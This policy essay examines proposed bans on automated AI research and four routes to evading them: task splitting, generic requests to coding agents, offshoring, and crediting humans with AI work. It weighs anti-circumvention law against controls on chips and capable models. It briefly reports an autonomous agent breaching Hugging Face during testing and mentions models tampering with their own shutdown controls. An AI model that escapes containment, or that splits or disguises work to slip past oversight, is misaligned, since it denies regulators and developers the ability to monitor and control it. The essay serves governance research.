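# How bans on automated AI research could be evaded, and whether the gaps can be closed

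## What a ban on automated AI research would forbid, and four ways around it

Automated AI research is research and development on AI systems in which AI does a large share of the work, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Legislators are interested in it because AI systems might help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people disagree about how much has to happen without humans before the term applies. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used it only for systems that design, build and train their own successors with no human driving each step (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since used it for any use of AI models to improve the next generation, with "full RSI" as the extreme case (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must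 Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If a statute banned "recursive self-improvement" without defining it, a court could read the ban narrowly, as covering something no AI can yet do, or widely, as covering work that AI companies have done for years.

Four proposals to forbid, limit or delay automated AI research appeared between November 2025 and November 2026: a draft treaty, two bills for the US Congress, and an outline of legislation from Amodei. Others have asked for limits without drafting any. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, repeats the UN human rights chief's call for countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until researchers have found out how to make it safe.

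### How AI research is done, and how much of it AI does

Work on a large AI model runs in a cycle. Someone has an idea, for example that a different order of training data would let a model learn faster, and someone turns it into code. The team then trains two models far below commercial size, one with the change and one without, and compares them. It tests the successful ideas again on larger models, since a gain on a small model can shrink or vanish on a bigger one. The developer then uses thousands of specialised chips for the main training run, which produces a new frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time). The last step is evaluation, in which the developer measures what the new model can do and how safely it behaves. The results suggest ideas for the next cycle.

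AI has taken over most of the coding step, at least at Anthropic. Scientific American, citing the company's figures, reported that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. A general-purpose coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code for any purpose. Because it can run code, it can also launch a small experiment, read the result and adjust the next one.

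Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though, and both of those numbers come from the company. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had agreed to let assess its models and safety practices, published a more useful figure in November 2026. It reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This is compatible with an eightfold increase in code, because the figures measure different things at different dates and coding is only part of the work. Larger tests, for example, still need chips and take days to run. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successor without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to soon.

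An invented project makes the proposals easier to compare. A company wants to train its next model more cheaply, and the work has five parts:

- a literature search, which collects published methods for efficient training;
- faster low-level code, meaning the short routines that carry out multiplications on the chips;
- a sweep of settings, in which hundreds of short training runs vary such things as how strongly the model corrects itself after each batch of examples;
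- a test suite, which checks that the cheaper recipe has not made the model worse;
- a write-up, which tells the training team what to change.

The low-level code makes each operation faster, and better settings reduce the number of operations the model needs. The project ends one step before a large training run, which is the event that is easiest for a regulator to notice.

### What each proposal would restrict

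The strictest proposal is a complete draft treaty that no state has adopted. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The proposed halt is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the halt.

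The MIRI draft regulates AI work by the size of a training run and by the subject of the research. It measures training runs in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer), bans runs above 10²⁴, and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. It also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the methods of checking compliance, whether a person or a machine does the research.

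Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend this one on the grounds that training is becoming more efficient. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, two years from now a run just under the 10²⁴ limit would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations today, and four years from now what takes 81 × 10²⁴. A limit on training size alone would therefore weaken over time because of projects much like the invented one, which is close to a textbook case of what the draft is meant to stop.

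They also conceded, in November 2025, that once an AI system can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference (the running of a finished model) as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. By METR's figure a year later, AI help nearly doubles one developer's pace. That is some way from full automation, but substantial automation is now hard to call a distant prospect.

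Of the two American bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is further along. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions have full text and are in committee. The bill's restrictions depend on the kind of AI system involved. An "advanced" system is, in general, one whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until that department had staff and rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that had not yet been released.

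The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it to include any system that could "easily be modified" to match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would punish attempts to circumvent the ban as well as breaches of it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", one of which is the capacity to modify their own functions. This provision treats self-improvement as a property of a system rather than something a research team does.

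So the cheaper-training project could probably go ahead openly during the pause, because its short runs on small models use far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. This assumes that the coding agent the company used did not itself count as a precursor. The company would still have to wait before applying the recipe to a covered model. In any case, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News gave the bill long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over the House in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), but unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

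The Human Control Over AI Act, planned by Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, comes closest to banning the loop by name. It would outlaw recursive self-improvement by AI models until federal safeguards exist and an agency has given its approval. It would also ban any model that, without human approval, rewrites its basic goals or tampers with the controls that contain it or shut it down, so the ban is triggered by what a model does. These details come from a summary Khanna gave CNBC in September. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, noted that her outlet had not seen the bill, and no text appears to have followed by early December. On 4 December Khanna was still speaking in general terms, telling a hearing that he wanted a treaty with China that included a global pause on recursive self-improvement. He conceded that a comprehensive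 treaty "will not happen tomorrow", as EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reported.

Without the bill's text, nobody can say whether it would cover the cheaper-training project. Suppose an engineer picks each of the five parts, hands them to an agent one at a time and approves the results. Under the narrow meaning of "self-improvement", no model has improved itself, because a person directed every step, but under the wide meaning this is a clear case of it.

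Amodei (2026) doesn't want a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposal exists only as what he describes as an early outline of possible legislation. Its fourth principle, a speed limit, would bar a company for 60 to 90 days from using a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. The restriction therefore depends on which model is used and when. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would bind only frontier companies, exempt safety work, and let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

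Under this rule the invented project never has to stop. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The exemption for safety work also raises a small drafting problem, because a test suite that checks whether a model has got worse could serve both safety and capability. Casar replied to Amodei the same evening that AI too powerful for humans to control needs to be banned, Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Gupta notes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that a new Congress is due in January, so lawmakers will soon be able to take up either approach.

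### Four routes around a rule

None of these proposals is in force, so there is no record of evasion, but a recent bill shows how a definition can miss its target. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers incidents outside "structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The incident behind the bill would therefore seem to fall outside it, even though nobody had tried to evade a rule.

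Each of the four routes below works in a similar way, by placing the conduct just beside the rule's trigger.

**Task splitting** means dividing a restricted project into parts that each look permitted when seen alone. The cheaper-training project is easy to divide. The literature search looks like library work, the test suite like something any software firm would write, and the sweep like routine tuning. An inspector who examines one part finds nothing to object to, because only the combination is restricted, and it may be known only to whoever planned it or appear only in the final write-up. To detect the project, an inspector would have to recognise that the results of five separate jobs all end up in one training recipe. Companies also divide large projects this way for ordinary reasons, so the division doesn't show intent to evade the ban.

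**Generic requests to coding agents** can hide the purpose of even a single task. The low-level code in the example multiplies large grids of numbers, as do programs for weather simulation and computer graphics. A request to make such code run faster need not mention AI, so the log that an inspector would later read wouldn't show the purpose either. Such work is also hard to treat as suspect, because Amodei, who proposed the speed limit, puts it at the harmless end of his scale. In the passage Lifland quotes, the uses of AI he calls "mundane and unremarkable" include improving the efficiency of mathematical operations on chips and writing code to filter data. Each request may well be harmless on its own, but the problem arises when an agent handles hundreds of them and together they make up most of a research programme.

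**Work in non-party states** requires no disguise. A company can carry out all five parts openly and lawfully in a state that has not joined an agreement and so is not bound by it. For a purely national statute, every foreign country is in effect a non-party. An inspector at home might notice staff or computing contracts moving abroad, or might notice only the result coming back, which in the example is a document of a few pages. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months; if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years. Those estimates cover rivals already at work and don't show how readily a project would move abroad to escape a rule. Both American bills implicitly acknowledge that domestic law leaves this route open,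 since they would have the government seek international agreements.

The last route is to **credit humans with the AI's work**. An agent designs the experiments, writes the code and drafts the report, but the company records three engineers as having done the work. An inspector could suspect this if the engineers could hardly have produced so much in the hours they worked, but that evidence becomes weaker as it becomes normal for engineers to work with agents all day.

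How much each route matters depends on the kind of rule. In the table, the first column of rules covers the MIRI draft's research restrictions, the next covers Khanna's bill and Amodei's waiting period, and the last covers the Sanders–Casar pause and the MIRI draft's limits on training size.

| Route | Rule against the research itself, whoever does it | Rule against automated research only | Limit on large or dangerous systems |
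|---|---|---|---|
| Task splitting | Serious: no single part looks restricted | Serious: no single part looks like AI research | Slight: small experiments are lawful anyway, and the large run stays large |
| Generic requests to coding agents | Serious: the purpose is missing from the request | Serious: the agent's work passes as ordinary programming | Slight: the origin of the code is irrelevant |
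| Work in non-party states | Serious | Serious | Serious, though a large run needs many chips, which other states can withhold |
| Credit given to humans | None | Decisive | None for limits on training size |

The rules differ most in the bottom row, where a company falsely credits its agent's work to three engineers. Under the MIRI draft, the company gains nothing, because the draft also forbids engineers to research cheaper training, and the false record names three people who claim to have done it. Under a rule like Khanna's, the same record is a complete defence, since a project that humans carried out is not a case of a model improving itself. The waiting period is even easier to evade, because the company doesn't have to claim that humans did the work. The rule lets the older model do the work it forbids to the new one, so the company only has to name the older model in its record.

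A drafter can make it useless to credit people falsely with an AI's work by banning the research for everyone. But the law would then also cover human scientists, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of them on Scher and colleagues' estimate of how many people have the skills, for work that was previously lawful and often admired. A ban on automated research alone leaves those people free to continue, which is much of its appeal to a legislature. However, a case under such a ban depends entirely on proving who did the research, which research managers have rarely had to do.

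## The case for treating evasion itself as a violation

Some supporters of a ban think careful drafting can close most of these gaps. They would broadly define restricted research (research that a law or agreement bans or places under monitoring), have an expert body update the definition, and punish anyone who arranges their work to fall outside it. MIRI's draft treaty and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act each contain parts of this approach.

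Unless the law punishes evasion, people are free to stay just inside a rule. In *Superior Oil v. Mississippi* (1930), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a person may deliberately go as close to a legal line as they can without crossing it. An anti-circumvention clause removes that freedom by making it a violation in itself to arrange one's conduct to escape the rule. American sanctions orders routinely include such a clause, forbidding transactions that evade a prohibition or have the purpose of evading it, as well as those that breach it.

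The best argument for such a clause in AI research is that drafters cannot list every technique in advance, and anyone planning to evade the list can read it. A rule about purpose still applies to techniques invented after it was written. It may also work without many convictions. Scher and colleagues point out that most researchers want to be law-abiding and gainfully employed. If a company's lawyers think that splitting up a project could send an executive to prison, the company probably won't start it, even if a jury might have acquitted the executive.

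### What Articles VIII and IX would restrict

Article VIII of the MIRI draft sets out which research counts as a step towards superintelligence or a threat to verification (the checking of compliance). In the November 2025 paper, Scher and colleagues list four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if these would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs;
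- methods of spreading training over many sites that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the limits on training size;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A second version of the treaty is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In this version, Article VIII is worded more broadly, and Article IX, on enforcement, allows closer surveillance of researchers.

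| Subject | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement in capability, or in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI | Only significant gains in capability or dramatic savings in computation |
| Training across many sites | All such methods, plus methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, plus methods designed to evade the limits |
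| AI that does not use machine learning | All research | Only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence |
| Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery | No express exemption | Permitted and encouraged, if it does not advance general capabilities |
| Monitoring of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |
| Interviews and embedded auditors | The treaty's own agency provides them | The United States and China provide them |

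Governments would accept the paper's narrower wording more readily, but it also leaves more room for evasion. Suppose the cheaper-training project from the previous section saves 15 percent of the computation. The book's version would prohibit it, because that version covers any gain in the efficiency of AI development. Under the paper's version, a defence lawyer would probably win by arguing that 15 percent isn't dramatic. Yet seven successive savings of 15 percent cut the computation by 68 percent, slightly more than the yearly fall of two-thirds that led the drafters to restrict research. Scher and colleagues write in their notes on the article that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, but the adverbs in their own text prevent it from doing so.

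The definitions in *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It deal with part of this problem. They count a large search over settings as a training run if it updates a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so an inspector could treat hundreds of short runs as one. Suppose the company makes 400 runs of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations each. Each run is far below the 10²² operations at which the paper would require approval, but together they use 2 × 10²², twice that threshold. If a drafter combined the two texts, inspectors could therefore catch the search by adding up its runs, without knowing its purpose. The other parts of the project involve little or no training, so this method would not catch them.

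An international body would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled. States would have to prevent prohibited research and monitor controlled research, which the body's Research Controls division could then review. The division could also reinterpret or move the boundaries as conditions changed, including at a researcher's request.

The controlled class could be the more useful one against evasion. If the division put the settings sweep in that class, and national law required companies to declare such work, a company would break the law simply by failing to declare the sweep. A prosecutor wouldn't have to connect it with the other four parts.

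Article VIII also forbids states to assist, encourage or share prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues wrote this paragraph for projects split between countries, but it suits projects split between teams equally well. If national law extended this prohibition to individuals, a contractor who knowingly wrote a test suite for prohibited research would have assisted that research, even though the test suite is lawful on its own.

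Under Article IX, each state would make a domestic agency responsible for enforcement. The agency would build relationships with researchers who work near the boundary of restricted research, so that they know where it is. It would also impose penalties strong enough to deter violations and run a secure channel for reporting accidental restricted discoveries. A researcher who accidentally found a more efficient method could then report it, and would have less of an excuse for keeping it.

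International inspectors could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations, including projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. The drafters consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical. They also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. It was reasonable to ignore most of these people in 2025, but as coding agents improve, more of these people could carry out a project like the one in the example.

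### What the Sanders–Casar bill does about circumvention

The American bill targets evasion more directly. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, it would penalize any person or entity that "attempts to violate or circumvent" its pauses and prohibitions. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

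The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it three weeks later. The circumvention penalties also appear in the press release on its introduction, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Neither the summary nor the release defines "circumvent". Another safeguard against evasion seems to have become weaker between the two documents. The words "easily be modified" in the first summary would have stopped a developer from keeping a system one step short of superintelligence. The release omits those words and requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains to count as superintelligence.

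The clause would probably do little about the cheaper-training project, because the pause never covered small experiments, so running them doesn't evade it. The clause would matter more if a developer split the training of one large model into pieces, each below the 10²⁵-operation threshold for an "advanced" system.

The bill could also cover the project through the coding agent. Casar says in the release that the bill would halt dangerous capabilities such as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". If the agent had that capacity, it would be unlawful whatever the company asked it to do, so splitting up the work would not avoid the ban. But accounts of this provision differ. Casar described it to reporters as a ban on systems that can modify their own functions, while Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the sponsors'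 section-by-section summary treats this ability as a warning sign.

Two further provisions would make evasion easier to prosecute. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the 20-year sentence could apply to certain company decision-makers who violate the law recklessly. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so a prosecutor would not have to show that they wanted the violation. Roll Call reports that firms would also have to submit plans to the new department before developing a system. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, so if a company left the real purpose out of its plan, prosecutors would have a simpler case to prove than circumvention.

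### How other law joins up separate acts

The nearest legal precedent for dealing with split transactions concerns cash. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to structure transactions to evade those reports, for example by dividing one large deposit into several small ones (now 31 U.S.C. § 5324). This is a crime even though each deposit would be lawful on its own and the money may come from a legal source.

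Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino where he owed $160,000. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The penalty then applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", which the majority took to mean that prosecutors had to prove he knew splitting the transactions was illegal, not just that he meant to avoid the reports. Congress removed that requirement within months. Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant knew of the reporting duty and split the transactions to evade it. The ordinary maximum sentence is five years, a quarter of what the Sanders–Casar bill would allow.

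An equivalent offence for AI research would be dividing a project to escape a restriction. In the running example, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company knew about the restriction and separated the five parts because of it. An email telling staff to keep the jobs apart so that the regulator won't connect them would be excellent evidence. Without such an email, the case would be much weaker than a cash case, because very few people have an innocent reason to buy ten cheques for $9,500 from ten banks, while dividing a research project is normal.

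How the steps fit together matters more in tax law. Under the step-transaction doctrine, a court can treat several formally separate steps as one transaction and tax the result. The court can choose from three tests, and the steps generally need to meet only one.

The strictest is the binding commitment test, which requires that the parties were already legally bound to take the later steps when they took the first. The cheaper-training project would fail this test because a company isn't contractually bound to finish its own internal plans. An outside contractor who had agreed to deliver all five parts would be bound.

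The end result test covers steps that the parties intended from the start as parts of a single outcome. To apply it here, the government would need a project plan, a budget or testimony showing that the company wanted the training recipe before the work began. If an engineer had written the low-level code a year earlier for another product, the test would not cover that code.

Under the interdependence test, a court considers whether a step would have been pointless without the others. The write-up clearly would have been, since it has nothing to report until the other steps are finished, and the same is largely true of the sweep. The test suite and the faster code are useful anyway, because the company can use them on models it already sells. The test would therefore link only some of the project's steps, but a court could apply it by examining the work itself, without a confession or an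 incriminating email.

These tests come from civil cases, in which the government only wants to collect the right amount of tax, so they would be a weak basis for a prison sentence. An agency could instead use them to decide when five jobs count as one project that needs approval, and prosecute companies that go ahead without that approval.

Conspiracy, by contrast, is punishable by prison. The general federal offence, 18 U.S.C. § 371, requires an agreement between at least two people to commit a crime, and an act by one of them towards it, even an innocent one. If two managers agreed to carry out research that they knew a statute prohibited, the literature search would complete the offence, and prosecutors could charge them before the recipe existed. An engineer who wrote the test suite without knowing of the plan would not be guilty. Nor would a single manager who handed all five parts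 to coding agents, because an AI agent is not a person in law and so can't be the second party to the agreement. Conspiracy law is otherwise the best precedent for a split project, but automation weakens it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted in the 1990s, solves the problem of outdated lists with a rule called the general purpose criterion. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The convention also has lists of chemicals, which determine what states must declare and open to inspection, but they don't limit the ban. Chlorine isn't on the lists because water companies need it, yet a chlorine bomb is still a chemical weapon. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists only in 2019, the year after the Salisbury poisonings in England,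 but the criterion had already made them illegal as weapons.

An AI treaty could forbid work on training methods except for permitted purposes, and inspectors could compare the work with the company's stated purpose. If the company claimed to be speeding up weather simulations, the low-level code would fit that claim, but hundreds of short language-model training runs would not. A prosecutor could rely on that mismatch instead of searching for a motive.

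The criterion has trouble with a company that may truthfully say it wants cheaper training only to save money. That purpose is peaceful, whereas nobody needs a tonne of nerve agent for peaceful purposes. The criterion would catch the company only if the drafters declared cheaper training of general-purpose models a prohibited purpose in its own right, and the ban would then once again depend mostly on how it defined the research.

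### Proof, fair notice and the power to change the list

Intent is harder to prove in a larger organisation. Five teams may each know about one part while nobody below the chief scientist knows about the whole. A federal appeals court considered similarly divided knowledge in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The court held that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, since companies divide knowledge into compartments. Other courts have been more cautious, and combining the harmless facts that five teams each know doesn't establish a plan to evade the law.

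Coding agents make this worse because an agent given a large goal will usually break it into smaller tasks by itself, and may pass them to other agents. The project ends up split although no human decided to split it, so a clause that depends on purpose applies to nobody. The recklessness standard in the Sanders–Casar bill works better here because it can cover a manager who recklessly ignores what a few hundred agents are producing.

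The drafters offer one reply in the definitions on the website of If Anyone Builds It, under which the treaty would presume that anyone developing AI without authorisation and above its size limits was aiming at superintelligence. Governments could accept this presumption between themselves, but an American criminal court couldn't, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not instruct jurors to presume intent. The presumption also wouldn't help against small experiments, because it applies only above the size limits.

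A more promising reply in the MIRI paper is to look for violations when a company uses its research results. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, and would treat a new method as evidence of restricted research. A cheaper training method is useful only once someone trains a model with it, and the company would then have to explain where the method came from, whichever teams or agents had worked on it.

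Fair notice is a separate difficulty. Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void if ordinary people have to guess at its meaning, and they may have to guess what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean in Article VIII. The draft lets researchers ask the Research Controls division where the boundary lies, which would count in its favour because in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) the Supreme Court was more lenient towards a vague rule if a business could seek clarification beforehand. The court also said that requiring knowledge or intent can make a vague law fairer. Dropping the intent requirement would therefore make convictions easier but also make the law more likely to be struck down.

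Research is a complication because papers and computer code can be protected speech. Scher and colleagues' main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information on certain nuclear subjects secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out unaided. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether this "born secret" doctrine is constitutional. The best chance to find out came in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing the design principle of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

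The power to update the list raises a further legal problem in the United States. An appeals court held in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) that later decisions by the parties to a treaty on the ozone layer did not automatically become enforceable American law. If the Research Controls division added a new training method to the prohibited class, Congress or a federal agency would probably have to adopt the change before anyone could go to prison for using that method. Congress could delegate this job to an agency in advance, as it has done for new drugs, but there would still be a delay, which matters because AI research moves quickly.

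Broad rules with severe penalties also tend to be used against people they were not meant for. After Congress copied the general purpose criterion into the criminal statute on chemical weapons, federal prosecutors used that statute against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the door and car of her husband's lover and caused a minor thumb burn. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to read the statute as covering her conduct. The structuring law has a worse record. The Internal Revenue Service used it to seize the bank accounts of small businesses whose money was legal, until public criticism led the agency to change its policy in 2014. Congress limited such seizures by law in 2019.

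The MIRI drafters can respond to this danger by pointing to their exemption for specific applications and to researchers' right to request changes. But companies and governments could also press the division to permit more. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter warned that a committee under such pressure could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it hadn't. He asked for a politically acceptable category that would still capture most of the dangerous research. One of the paper's authors replied that the team had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII, and might spend a couple of months on them as a next project. This is a serious gap in the case for drafting a ban that holds, because an anti-circumvention clause can only be as clear as the prohibition it protects.

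The commenter had offered some tests of his own, calling them bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. One would require researchers to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact. Predicting text would be too broad to qualify. This would rule out the cheaper-training project if its purpose was known. Another test would ban any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. It would ban the training recipe, but it would also ban the low-level code, which speeds up weather simulations as well as language models.

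## The case for restricting chips and capable models instead

Both of those tests depend on how a researcher describes the work, and a company writes its own descriptions. Chips and trained models are harder to misdescribe. Anyone who wants to know whether a cheaper training recipe works has to train models with it, on specialised chips that cost around $30,000 each. Anyone who wants AI to do most of the research also has to run a model capable of it. So another approach is to control these inputs. If inspectors know where the chips are and what runs on them, what a project is called and who gets the credit matter much less.

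Restricting chips is more practical than it may sound because a few companies dominate the supply chain. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. Only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but the whole system would be hard to copy in secret, unlike a training recipe, which fits in a few pages.

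Automation strengthens the case for restricting chips. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI research now takes both human experts and computing power. Once models can do the experts' work, it will take only computing power, and a regulator who controlled the chips would control the one remaining input. Scher, who is also first author on the MIRI draft, doesn't think controlling chips would be enough without a ban on research, but his two papers describe most of the mechanisms that input controls would need.

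### Registering the chips

The MIRI draft measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, after an Nvidia chip for AI data centres. Any group of chips with more capacity or more memory than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a facility that its government has declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips count as a group if they share a site, have a fast enough connection or work together on one job. Governments would have 120 days to find and move these groups, and would update a register of the chips at least every 90 days. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction.

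This part of the draft forbids splitting up a cluster, or moving chips from site to site, to stay below the limit. That rule should be easier to enforce than one against splitting up research, because an inspector can count chips.

The drafters chose 16 chips partly to fit their limits on training. They assume the chips work with 8-bit numbers and use half their theoretical capacity for useful operations, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the point where a training run needs approval, and two years to reach the outright ban at 10²⁴. The owner of an unregistered cluster could break the approval rule in about a week, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

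The agreement also bans further training of models that existed before it above 10²³ operations, a lower limit than the main ban's because these models have a head start. Between 50 and 100 of them had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download. Sixteen chips would reach the lower limit in about ten weeks, so enforcing it depends more on finding small clusters than enforcing the main ban does.

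Small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100 equivalents from signs such as their buildings and power use. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit well below the size they are confident could be found, because a higher limit would permit too much training. They would consider lowering it to eight.

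### What inspectors could learn from a registered chip

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know what it is being used for. Training with current methods requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow cables between chips effectively limit them to inference. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, ask the operator to declare each job, and rerun some of those jobs to check whether the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring hardware inside the chips might eventually make on-site inspectors unnecessary, but the drafters cite an estimate that robust versions would take two to five years to develop.

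A regulator who can tell training from inference can enforce a limit on large training runs, but would need more than that to enforce a restriction on research. The project to make training cheaper uses small training runs that are otherwise lawful, and a coding agent that runs on inference.

Scher's 2026 paper is about this harder problem. He asks how governments could verify restrictions on AI research, especially inside countries that have signed an agreement, and leaves open which research they should restrict. He lists 28 mechanisms, including rewards for whistleblowers, sting operations and lie detectors. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what registered chips do, and three for stopping capable models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading. Some of the mechanisms aren't ready to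 use, and Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify such restrictions overall.

One chip mechanism is workload classification, in which software would use a job's power draw, its memory use and the organisation behind it to estimate whether it belonged to a restricted project. Cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining in a similar way, but mining is easier to recognise because it repeats one distinctive calculation. The hundreds of short runs in the cheaper-training project would look like anyone else's small training runs. Classification would work better if an agreement banned all new training, since the software would then only have to separate training from inference. Scher expects most realistic bans to be harder to enforce this way.

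He is more hopeful about reviewing training code, as inspectors would under the MIRI draft to check that a run uses only approved methods. An automated reviewer could check all training on registered clusters, or only runs above a certain size. The review could even expose research done on hidden chips, because anyone who discovered a better method there would want to use it on a large cluster, and inspectors know about the large clusters.

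Some improvements would be hard for the reviewer to spot. A settings sweep may change only a few numbers in otherwise familiar code, so the list of approved methods would need to specify which values are allowed. Better training data may not appear in the code at all. Scher suggests a separate review of data, but the techniques for proving which data a model was trained on need more research.

### Keeping capable models away from the research

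The other input is the model that does the research. Registered chips could be made to run only models on an approved list. Scher prefers this to a list of banned models because nobody can reliably show that a given model is unable to do AI research. A developer could try to get a model approved by removing relevant material from its training data, making it "unlearn" that material, or training it to refuse requests for AI research, but all these methods are currently easy to defeat. The chip would also have to prove which model it was running. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

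Governments could instead stop developers from building models that are good at AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule that limits computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. A low score is weak evidence, though, because someone may later get better work out of the same model with further training or better tools. The rule would also be expensive, because it would probably make models worse at all programming, one of the main things people pay for.

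Another approach is to stop capable models from spreading, through better security at AI companies and rules about publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters). Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's knowledge. Scher doubts that a company's security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing the weights.

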